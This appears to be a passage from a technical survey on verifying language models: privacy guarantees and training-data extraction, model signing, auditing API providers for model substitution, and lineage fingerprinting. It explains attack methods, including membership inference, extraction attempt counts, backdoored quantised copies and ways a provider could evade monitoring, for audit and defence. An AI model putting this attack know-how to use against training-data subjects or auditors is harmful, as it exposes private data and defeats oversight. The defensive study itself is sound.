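A procedure that published one random record out of *N* would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*N*. For VaultGemma, 1/*N* is about 0.8 × 10^−10, which is below the stated δ, so the two parameters alone would permit publishing a random training sequence. VaultGemma's actual training doesn't do this. With the type of noise it uses, δ covers rare outcomes in which one sequence has somewhat more influence than ε allows. But a reader who sees only the parameters can't tell whether δ covers harmless outcomes like these or the publication of a whole sequence.

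Differential privacy greatly reduced the models' quality. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, added a test of factual accuracy to Google's benchmarks. They prompted each model to write Wikipedia articles on given topics and had another model check each claim against the real article. The last two rows of the table show their results.

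| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B, no privacy | GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Correct claims in articles on AI | 43.2 | 51.9 | 27.7 |
| Correct claims in articles on science | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

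In announcing VaultGemma, Sinha and McKenna (2025) judged it comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. The results on the science articles are less favorable. VaultGemma did no better on them than GPT-2, even though the articles all date from after 2020, so VaultGemma had probably trained on them and GPT-2 could not have.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 6 billion weights on new Wikipedia articles, protecting the text in units of 512 tokens. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims about AI topics were correct. After fine-tuning, 37.7% were correct without differential privacy, 33.8% at an ε of 16, and 31.6% at an ε of 8. At an ε of 8, the model had learned no measurable facts from the articles, although its training loss had kept falling. The private models filled the gaps with false statements instead of leaving them out, so the loss of accuracy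 is a safety problem for a hospital.

A later private model, in *DP-OPD* (2026), is much smaller, with 82 million weights. It has an ε of 2 and a δ of 1/*N*, and was trained partly on the outputs of a larger model. The guarantee covers only the data used in its private training, not what the larger model had learned before. The *VaultGemma* report warns about the same gap in private fine-tuning, where a developer may call a model "private" even though the guarantee leaves out nearly all of its training text.

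### Facts that appear more than once

The guarantee applies to one unit at a time, but a fact can appear in many. If a fact appears in *k* sequences, removing it takes *k* single-sequence changes. Each change allows another factor of e^ε, so the limit for the fact uses *k*ε instead of ε. With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit on the true-positive rate rises from 0.74% for one sequence to 5.5% for two, 40% for three and practically 100% for four. A more careful calculation for a particular training method may give lower limits, but they still rise with every repetition.

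Sinha and McKenna acknowledged that although VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in a single sequence, it can in general provide a fact that occurs in many. Google created some of this repetition itself by sampling some documents up to seven times to give better sources more weight. Each copy counts as a separate unit, so a secret that someone wrote once, in one document, could appear in seven sequences, and the limit for it would be meaningless.

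Sinha and McKenna recommended protecting everything from one user as a single unit when the developer knows which records belong to which person. A hospital could do this with its patients' files, but it is much harder with web pages, because a page about someone usually comes from somebody else.

A model may fail to learn repeated facts even when the privacy guarantee for them is weak. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small language model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and repeated some more often than others. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At an ε of 30, it needed 60 repetitions per pass to learn a fact. At an ε of 13 or less, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 900 times in total. If these results carry over to larger models, private training on a small dataset suppresses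 facts well beyond what the proof guarantees, including facts the developer wants the model to learn.

### Membership inference

Attackers can also test a finished model directly to infer whether a given record was in its training data. A model usually predicts text from its training data slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on, but some text is easy for any model to predict. The strongest attacks correct for this with *reference models*. The attacker trains many models of the same kind, each on a random half of a pool of records, so that about half of the models have trained on any given record. The attacker then checks whether the target model's response to the record is more like the responses of the models that trained on it or those that didn't.

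Researchers used to judge membership inference attacks by average accuracy, which can be misleading. For example, suppose two attacks are tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A identifies 20 of the members with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else. It is right 50.5% of the time, hardly better than guessing, but it fully exposes those 20 people. Attack B labels 60% of members and 40% of non-members as members. It is right 60% of the time, but nobody it labels a member is more than 60% likely to be one. The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate (FPR) shows the difference. At an FPR of 0.1%, attack A finds at least 2% of the members, while attack B finds only 0.15% if it reaches that FPR by keeping a random selection of its positive results.

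Measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1% takes a lot of data. A test with 1,000 non-members would produce about one false alarm, and the tester would need around 100,000 non-members to know the rate to within 10% of its true value.

Even attack A is less alarming if members are rare, for the same reason that a good backdoor detector flags mostly clean models when backdoors are rare. At an FPR of 0.1%, 95% of the candidates it flags are members if half of all candidates are members, but only 2% are if 1 candidate in 1,000 is a member. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that the near-perfect precision of LiRA, one of the leading attacks, dropped substantially for well-trained models when the evaluation used realistic membership rates. The attack was still useful for ranking records by risk.

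### Tests on language models

Training reference models takes so much computing power that for years nobody knew how well the strongest attacks would work on large language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models, ranging from 10 million to 1 billion weights, and used 128 in each of their main attacks. They mainly reported the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. They chose the AUC because it is easier to present than true-positive rates at many thresholds, but like accuracy, it is an average.

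When models made one pass through a dataset of the usual size, the AUC stayed below 0.7, with 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights and 0.553 for one with a billion. Exposure rose with model size when Hayes and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, but not when the dataset grew with the model. Repetition increased exposure here too. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.74.

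Records used near the end of training were easier to identify than early ones, and for many records the verdict could change if the same training run used its batches in a different order. A developer who finds a patient's record hard to detect in one model therefore can't assume that it will be equally hard to detect in the next.

Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of around 0.8 with attacks that needed much less compute. Many of them had taken members from before the end of the model's training period and non-members from after it. *CheckMIABench* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members are articles from after the start of 2023. A simple classifier that only counts words, without using the model, identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark.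 Words can reveal when an article was written, since one that mentions COVID-19, for example, cannot date from 2016. A difference in topic between the two groups would also let a classifier tell them apart without the model.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) avoids this problem by matching members and non-members on three characteristics, and by removing non-members whose text also occurs in the training data. The benchmark uses models from the OLMo family, whose developers have publicly documented the training data. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68, close to what Hayes and colleagues found with different models. Curated mathematical texts were much easier to detect than any other kind of data, so part of a dataset can be more exposed even if the average for the whole dataset is low.

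### Extraction as a probability

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In an *extraction* attack, the attacker gets the model to produce it. Evaluators usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a training text and check whether it continues with the next 50. Because a language model picks its words partly at random, the result is a probability. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability

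$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A text with a 1% chance of appearing per attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, so a test that prompts the model only once will miss most such texts. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the chance per attempt, *p*, without making any attempts, by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each correct token. For a 50-token text, *p* is 61% if each token has a probability of 99%, but only 0.5% if each has a probability of 90%.

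The number of attempts needed for a given chance of success measures attacker effort. Hayes and colleagues calculated it for the 1,000 records that their membership attack had most confidently identified as members of the training data of a model with 140 million weights. Of these records, 713 were in fact members. For the member easiest to extract, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success, which implies a chance of success per attempt, *p*, of 1 in 100,000. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, generating 230,000 continuations of 50 tokens would cost about $12. But an attacker who doesn't know the text would also have to recognise it among the 230,000 continuations.

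They also found no correlation between how exposed a record was to membership inference and how exposed it was to extraction, so a developer can't substitute a test of one for a test of the other.

The *VaultGemma* report includes an extraction test on about a million samples of the training data. The model reproduced none of them, even allowing for small differences. If the samples were independent, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 in a million for text chosen in the same way. Diwan, Wang and Alabi objected in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that random samples mostly contain text that occurs once, which models almost never memorise. They tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public dataset, and it reproduced 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, which is about twice the size and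 was trained on the same mix of data without differential privacy, reproduced 10.9%.

The two results are compatible with each other and with the guarantee, which gives little protection to text that occurs five times. Diwan and colleagues could count repetitions only in the Pile, so nobody outside Google knows how often these passages occurred in VaultGemma's training data. They also asked VaultGemma for the contact details of people with common first names. In 2 of 200 answers, the details matched a real person, but without the training data they couldn't tell whether the model had memorised those details.

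The share of passages that VaultGemma reproduced rose from 7.6% with one attempt per passage to 9.8% with five. If every passage had had the same 7.6% chance on each attempt, the share would have risen to 33%. The difference suggests that the model reproduces some passages nearly every time and most almost never. The formula for repeated attempts works for a single text with a known *p*, but using an average rate in it can greatly overstate how much an attacker gains from more attempts.

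An extraction rate also needs a baseline. A model can complete the alphabet, a famous quotation or a standard software licence without having memorised any particular document. Diwan and colleagues therefore excluded repetitive passages and those whose endings already appear in their beginnings. A stricter test would compare the model with one trained without the passage. If both are equally likely to produce it, the output is not evidence that the passage was in the training data.

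### Books and storage capacity

The same calculation can cover a whole book. Hayes and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which researchers extracted pieces of copyrighted books from models with public weights. An evaluator can divide a book into short passages, calculate *p* for each one from the text before it, and report the share at or above some threshold. Suppose a model gives 130 of a novel's 2,600 passages a *p* of at least 50%, and 780 a *p* of at least 0.1%. The evaluator could report that the model has memorised 5% or 30% of the novel, depending on the threshold. The lower threshold may be the relevant one for an attacker who can make thousands of attempts, and the higher one for a publisher who worries about what ordinary users will see.

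A model's *capacity* limits how much it can memorise. A model with 1 billion weights of 16 bits each can hold at most 16 billion bits of information. Divided among VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.001 bits per token, so the model can't have stored most of its training data.

A model can't use every bit of a weight for storage, so its practical capacity must be lower than 16 bits per parameter (weight). A researcher could estimate this capacity by training models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, and measuring how many bits of the strings each model can reproduce. This is harder with ordinary text, because the researcher has to separate what the model memorised from what it could predict without memorising.

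A limit based on a model's capacity requires no assumptions about the attacker, but it doesn't ensure that any particular person's data stays private. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so a model with a capacity of 16 billion bits could store nearly 5 million phone numbers in just 1% of it.

### Upper and lower bounds

Differential privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, while a successful attack gives a lower bound. Rearranging the limit on the true-positive rate shows how to compare them:

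$$\varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}$$

Hayes and colleagues tested their attack on a pool of records, half of which were members of the training set. Of the 1,000 records the attack ranked highest, 713 were members and 287 were not. The true-positive rate was therefore about 2.5 times the false-positive rate, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least about 0.9 for that training procedure. There is no upper bound on ε because they trained the model without clipping or noise. The true ε could be 1 or 50, and a better attack could only raise the lower bound.

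| Measure | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | The most that any attacker can learn about one protected unit | Facts spread over several units; mistakes in the software |
| Capacity | The most that the weights can hold about the whole dataset | How much of it concerns one person |
| Membership inference | What a known attack achieves | What a better attack would achieve |
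| Extraction of chosen texts | How readily the model recites those texts | Other texts and other prompts |
| Extraction of a random sample | The average rate for text of that kind | Rare texts with a high rate |

A failed attack puts no upper bound on how much a model reveals. Before Hayes and colleagues' experiments, membership attacks that used little compute had often done no better than guessing on language models, and a developer could have taken that as evidence of safety. The attack with reference models then easily beat guessing. The million samples that VaultGemma didn't recite are better evidence because they support an estimate of the recitation rate for the population they came from, but that estimate doesn't cover the repeated passages.

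Some developers may still prefer to rely on attacks because the proof reduces model quality. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* argues that ordinary methods of preventing overfitting give strong protection in practice, with no loss of accuracy. Relying on attacks is reasonable for data of low sensitivity. For medical records, the developer would be assuming that nobody will find a better attack during the patients' lifetimes, and could not withdraw every copy of the weights after release.

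Attacks are also useful to developers who do have a proof, because a lower bound above the claimed upper bound reveals a mistake. Suppose a developer claims an ε of 2 for each record, with a negligible δ. A tester adds randomly chosen records to the training data and detects 2% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That requires an ε of at least 3, so the claim is false. Perhaps the software clips gradients incorrectly, or some records appear twice. If the tester had detected only 0.5%, the result would have been consistent with an ε of 2, but also with an ε of 20 and a poor attack.

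## Verifying which model a file or service contains

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one set of weights. A hospital that downloads a file named "VaultGemma" needs to know that the file contains those weights, and a hospital that queries a service of that name needs to know that those weights produce the answers. Both are questions of authenticity, meaning the integrity of content and stated origin. This definition suits a file well but is harder to apply to a service, because the user receives answers and never sees the weights.

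### Signing a file

A hash can show that a file has changed but not who made it. A *digital signature* can show both. The developer calculates it with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The developer's software hashes every file in the release, which can include settings and datasets as well as weights, and lists the hashes in a *manifest*. It then signs the manifest and saves the signature separately, without changing the model files. The user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

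Sigstore, an open-source signing system, spares developers from having to protect the same signing key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a developer proves their identity through an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. The instructions in Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) require the user to state which account should have signed. Otherwise, an attacker could sign a counterfeit from their own account and it would pass the check.

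### Coverage, revocation and detection

*Signature coverage* is the share of model loads in which the software verified a signature from the expected signer before running the model. It counts loads rather than published models because a signature protects only users who check it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the signing format, reports that model catalogues run by NVIDIA and Google are adopting it, but there seems to be no public figure for how often users verify signatures. For ordinary software, *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) tested assistants built on six AI models and found that none ran a verification command before installing a package.

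A model load should count as verified only if the signature covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack on releases in which the developer signed the weights but not the templates that wrap the user's text. Signing the whole release prevents this attack.

*Revocation time* runs from the theft of a signing key until users' software stops accepting it. Suppose a developer notices a theft after 9 days and takes 1 day to revoke the key, and users' software stops accepting it 3.5 days later on average. The revocation time is 13.5 days. If 200 people a day load a counterfeit during that time, 2,700 do so in total. Revocation time is much closer to a mean time to repair than any metric available for stolen weights, because users can replace the counterfeit with the real model.

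Developers who sign with Sigstore have no long-lived key to steal, but an attacker could take over a developer's account and sign files with it. Those signatures would remain valid until the developer told users to reject them. They would also appear in Sigstore's public log, so the delay before that warning depends mainly on how soon somebody checks the log. Sigstore advises signers to monitor the log for their own identity.

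*Detection coverage* is the share of counterfeits that the checks stop. A tester can estimate it by planting altered copies. If the software rejects all 60 of them, the owner can be 95% confident that it would reject at least 95% of counterfeits that arrive by the same routes. But attackers will look for other routes. If 5% of loads skip the signature check, they will target those loads, so signature coverage of 95% doesn't mean that 95% of attacks fail.

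### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that somebody who controlled the key or account signed these exact files. It doesn't show that the signer trained the model, or trained it honestly. The outside company in Goldwasser and colleagues' example could sign its backdoored loan classifier, and a thief could sign stolen weights in their own name. An intruder who swaps the files just before signing gets the developer's valid signature on the replacements. For a signed file, "origin" therefore means who released it, not necessarily where its contents came from.

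Many users also never run the files that the developer signed, but download a *quantised* copy, in which somebody else has rounded the weights to about 4 bits each so that the model fits on an ordinary computer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest quantiser's signature on a backdoored copy is just as valid as an honest quantiser's signature on a clean copy. A user could rule out a backdoor added this way by repeating the rounding from the signed original and comparing hashes. Software projects already do something similar. Debian, a version of Linux, can rebuild more than 96% of its packages bit for bit in its own tests.

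Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models, and none recorded everything needed for such a check. Of these, 148 lacked only a record of the software environment. They then tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories. The published descriptions were not enough to reproduce any of the 4-bit files. Seven of the eight files matched exactly once Liu and Tsai added the precision used for each part of the model and a compiler setting that controls whether a multiplication and an addition share one rounding step.

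In another model, that compiler setting changed the file's bytes but had no measurable effect on the quality of the model's text. A hash comparison would reject one of the two honest copies, but a check that tolerates small differences could let an attacker's changes through. Liu and Tsai estimated that honest variation could hide scattered changes to about 0.2% of the weights, or 3 million weights in a model of 1.5 billion. A targeted edit also escaped their statistical test. They therefore based their proposed protocol on exact rebuilding. Exact rebuilding still fails if the original developer chose weights that become harmful when somebody rounds them honestly.

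### Testing the answers

Someone who uses a model through a service has no file to hash, so they can test the claim that the service runs model M only statistically, by comparing its answers with answers from M.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out the method that later audits build on. The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. Let *p* and *p′* be two answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, *q* and *q′* two answers from the service, and *k* the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two sources is

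$$D = E[k(p,p')] + E[k(q,q')] - 2\,E[k(p,q)]$$

averaged over the prompts. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and *D* is zero. In a sample, *D* varies by chance, so the user shuffles the pooled answers many times to see how large it gets when the labels mean nothing. The service fails if its *D* is larger than 95% of the shuffled values.

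With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test detected quantisation or watermarking in a median of 77% of cases (its *power*). Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and 11 failed. If all 31 had served the models unaltered, a 5% false-alarm rate would have produced one or two failures.

A provider can weaken the test by substituting only some answers. Suppose every answer is one word, the real model answers "yes" half the time, and a cheaper one answers "yes" 70% of the time. *D* is then 0.08 if the cheaper model handles every query. *D* is proportional to the square of the share of queries substituted, so it falls to 0.02 if the provider sends half of them to the cheaper model, and to 0.0008 if it sends 10%.

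*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) obtained much worse results from the same kind of test. For quantised versions of smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, which is no better than guessing when the false-alarm rate is also 5%. Power measured on one set of models and prompts evidently can't be assumed for another.

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can make a more sensitive comparison. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares one answer per prompt from the service with answers from the local copy, typically 100 per prompt according to *DiFR* (2025). If the models are the same, the service's answers should be spread evenly when ranked among the local copy's answers. Outside auditors have no such copy of a closed model, so they have to use the developer's own service as the reference.

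### An audit of resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked which models unofficial resellers of OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek models were supplying. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers and tested eight models from each of three services. Their main method was *fingerprinting*, which sends a service chosen questions and looks for the closest match to its answers in a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was a different model from the one on sale.

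To measure the error rates, they built six services of their own, three honest and three not.

| Method | Honest services flagged | Substitutions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprinting | 3% | 5% |
| Model equality testing | 4.7% | 18.7% |

At a 3% false alarm rate, one would expect fewer than one false alarm in 24 tests. But the three substitutions in this trial imitated ones that the fingerprinting had already reported, so the 5% is a poor guide to substitutions it can't detect. Four of the 11 apparent substitutes were larger or newer than the model on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller who wanted to save money would be unlikely to do that, so some of these matches may be mistakes. Zhang and colleagues treated a match as evidence of substitution, not proof.

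Accuracy is a poor guide to which model a service is running, because different models can have similar scores and the same model may score differently across services. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on one science test, 44.6% and 42.9%, although the real GPT-4o-mini does much better at competition mathematics. The fingerprint for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet their versions scored about 37% on medical exam questions, while Google's own service scored 84%. A doctor could not rely on those answers whatever the cause, which Zhang and colleagues could not establish. A fault in how the resellers handled requests might produce such a result even with the right weights.

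### Silent updates

Comparing a service's current outputs with its earlier ones requires no trusted copy of the model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted a change only if the average moved far outside its usual range.

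They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of monitoring, or 0.86 per service per year. Sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 0.6 and 1.2. This is a classical failure rate, with a mean time between changes of about 14 months, but it averages over very different providers. Fireworks' services averaged 2.2 suspected changes a year, while OpenAI's had none in 6.9 years of combined monitoring. OpenAI's result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.43 a year if the method misses nothing. One upgrade can also affect many of a provider's services at once, so the changes may not be independent.

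The method costs $0.14 a year for each service at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, while hourly model equality testing costs $146. In experiments on small models, it distinguished changed models from unchanged ones with an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.67 for equality testing. However, only 23% of the services on a large marketplace return the probabilities the method needs.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but some prompts leave two tokens almost exactly tied. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, so the replies start to agree. Suppose a prompt used to produce each of two tokens half the time. Three new replies will all agree with probability 1/4 even if nothing has changed, so one prompt is not enough to detect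 a change reliably. With five independent prompts, the probability that this happens on all of them is 1/1,024. Hourly checks would still raise more than eight false alarms a year, so an operator has to check whether the change lasts.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues also used five prompts and three replies, and reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. In 23 days they found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the provider had replaced the model with an entirely different one. Nobody has confirmed the others or most of the 37 in the earlier study. Two providers refused to give details.

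Providers could evade such monitoring by recognising the test queries and sending them to the old model. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes a trusted auditor who holds secret test material and examines the user-visible summaries of a model's reasoning.

### When two models count as the same

All of these tests detect differences, and someone has to decide which differences matter.

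| Change | Does the weight file change? | Can tests of the answers detect it? | Who might still call it the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Yes | Often | A user who needs similar quality |
| A new system prompt | No | Often | Someone checking which weights a provider uses |
| One small step of further training | Yes | The most sensitive tests usually can | Most users, but not a regulator who assessed the old version |
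| Other users' queries in the same batch | No | Yes, if the test is sensitive enough | Nearly everyone |

A *system prompt* is text that the provider adds before the user's question. In 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok ran with an improperly modified system prompt on three occasions. Its behaviour changed, but a signature on the weights would have remained valid, so a user who cares about behaviour has to count the prompt as part of the model.

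The last row limits precision. A provider's chips process many queries together, and the mix of queries affects how the chips round numbers. Gao and colleagues' test has the null hypothesis that the two distributions are exactly equal, so with enough samples the test would reject even an honest service because of this rounding. Accepting any distance up to some tolerance would be more sensible, but a tolerance wide enough to pass every honest service could also pass a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large distances between copies of the same model even at a reputable provider, and Gao and colleagues found services that were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

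### Hardware attestation

A provider can use *hardware attestation* to give users evidence of what a machine has loaded. A chip hashes the software it loads, and possibly the weights, and signs the hashes with a key built in by the manufacturer. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. If both checks pass, a genuine chip loaded that software. The software must also sign each answer or encrypt the connection, because otherwise the provider could show an attestation from one machine and answer from another.

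The chip runs the model once, at close to normal speed, so the overhead is small. The main drawback is the trust the method requires. Song (2026) objected in *FlashProve-Next* that users have to rely on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and that the method works only on certain chips. According to noze's company blog post *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from the H100 chip's protections. This is a serious gap if the provider is the suspect, because the provider has the chip in its own building.

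### Proofs of inference

A *cryptographic proof of inference* needs no trusted chip. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. It sends each answer with a proof that applying the committed weights to the user's request gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof, but producing it is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that checking usually takes milliseconds to seconds.

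*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 7 billion weights and 2.4 seconds to check it. Newer systems are faster. The figures in *Sable* (2026) imply roughly 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for a model with 32 billion weights, though on a faster chip than zkLLM's and without hiding the weights. Another approach in *Towards Verifiable AI* takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to a computation and 12 milliseconds to check it. It relies on the observation that different models produce distinguishable internal values, which is weaker than a cryptographic guarantee because somebody may find an exception.

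Most full proofs also concern a version of the model that calculates with integers, while providers normally use floating-point numbers. The two can round differently and choose different words, in which case an honest provider can't prove its own answer. Song's design instead checks random samples of the floating-point calculation and allows for rounding. If a share σ of the work is wrong, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is

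$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

For σ = 0.5 and 105 samples, this is 2^−105. A dishonest provider could try again with new random choices, but even after 2^64 attempts its chance of success would be at most about 2^−41, or 1 in 2 trillion. The design takes 105 samples for each of three kinds of work, or 315 in all.

With σ set to 0.5, a provider can skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the words, and still pass. Song argued that real cheating is cruder. For example, sending a request to a cheaper model makes all of the work wrong. Lowering σ to 0.1 takes 2,073 samples and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much computation. Even in a setting with weaker security, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. These results come from a single researcher's preprint.

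A commitment fixes the weights and, in Song's design, the hidden system prompt, so the provider can't silently update either under the same commitment. It doesn't establish whose weights they are, so a provider could commit to a cheap model from the start, advertise it under a famous name and still prove that every answer came from the committed model. The developer can prevent this by signing the commitment, which assures users of a service about the model's content and origin just as a signed file assures people who download it. Both groups still have to assume that the developer is honest.

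## Verifying where a model and its training data came from

A developer can validly sign a model that it built from another company's weights, or trained on data other than what it claims. A user who cares about this needs to know the model's *lineage*, the chain of models and datasets it derives from. An outsider can look for signs that one model derives from another by comparing the two finished models. Verifying that a developer trained a model on particular data usually requires records that the developer kept during training, and verifying that a dataset comes from its stated source requires a record from whoever collected the data.

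### Independent random starts

Training normally starts from random weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to define derivation, calling two models independent if their random starting weights were independent. A fine-tuned model is not independent of its base model, because its training began from the base model's weights. Two models that different teams trained from scratch on the same data are independent, and a distilled copy is independent of the original model if it started from its own random weights.

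This definition leaves out some of what developers complain about. For example, OpenAI's accusation that DeepSeek distilled its models would not count as a claim of derivation. But the definition depends on whether a specific past event happened, so it needs no threshold for how similar two models may be.

### Inserted marks

A *watermark* is a mark that a developer puts into a model or its outputs to recognise them later. *Matrix-Driven Instant Review* (Zhang, 2025) describes one that works like a harmless backdoor. The developer adds random pairs to the training data, each with a meaningless key and response. If the response is six random hexadecimal digits, an unrelated model has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of producing it. In one case, the keys were rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing, and the responses were the modern characters. These pairs helped expose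 Llama3-V as a copy of the Chinese model MiniCPM.

The 1 in 16.8 million figure holds only if the developer chose the pair before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anyone could send a model a random key, note the response and claim to have planted both. A developer can rule this out by publishing a hash of the pairs in advance. Outsiders still can't run the test until the developer reveals a key, and then the suspect model's owner can train the model to respond differently.

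Other watermarks mark a model's text. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, describe a method in which a secret key puts part of the vocabulary on a "greenlist", and the model slightly favours those tokens. If half the tokens in unmarked text would be on the list by chance, and the watermark raises that share to 60%, a 400-token text would contain about 240 greenlist tokens. Fewer than 1 in 20,000 unmarked texts of that length would contain as many. Yoon and colleagues warn that fine-tuning the model or paraphrasing its text with another model can remove the watermark. Attackers have also imitated a provider's watermark to frame the provider for text it didn't produce.

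### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* here is a characteristic that identifies a model although nobody planted it. A model's outputs can be misleading as a fingerprint because fine-tuning on code can change them a lot. Zhu and colleagues compared the next-token probabilities of Llama 2 with those of other models. CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed from it more than two independently trained models did.

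Comparing weights directly also fails if whoever copied the model has reordered the units in each layer or, as *FNF* (2026) points out, rescaled the weights. Measures that ignore the order of the units can overstate similarity. The same paper found that CKA, a common measure of similarity between models' internal values, gave high scores to clearly unrelated models. Zhang also got CKA scores above 0.9 for some pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which have no known common origin. A similarity score of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

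### Comparing a model with shuffled copies of itself

Zhu and colleagues found a way to answer that question without collecting a large set of unrelated models. Random starting weights treat all the units in a layer alike, and the usual training methods preserve this symmetry. If two models are independent, unit 5 in one is no more likely to resemble unit 5 in the other than unit 812. A tester can therefore shuffle the first model's units *T* times and measure its similarity to the second model each time. If *m* shuffled copies are at least as similar to the second model as the original is, then

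$$p = \frac{1+m}{T+1}$$

This *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are independent. It can't go below 0.01 with 99 shuffles. To get smaller values, Zhu and colleagues paired each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and checked whether the pairs followed the original order.

They tested 21 models with the same architecture. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 were related, and the pairing tests gave p-values of practically zero for all 69. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on 750 billion more tokens since Llama 2, 37.5% as many as Llama 2's own training used. A separate test on larger models linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

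The proof that the p-values are exact requires assumptions about only one of the two models. A developer who knows how it trained its own model can therefore rely on the false-positive rate without trusting the competitor. The proof does not guarantee that the test will detect a copy, because a related pair will look independent if the copier reorders the units after fine-tuning.

### Disguised and partial copies

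Zhu and colleagues designed a robust test to catch reordered copies. Each unit in many language models has two sets of incoming weights, and the researchers conjectured that a copier who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way to keep the model's answers unchanged. The test pairs up the two models' units separately for each set and checks whether the pairings agree. Its results are not provably exact p-values, but for 141 unrelated pairs of models they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The test still detected a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 after the researchers retrained from scratch any one of the 32 layers that contain such units.

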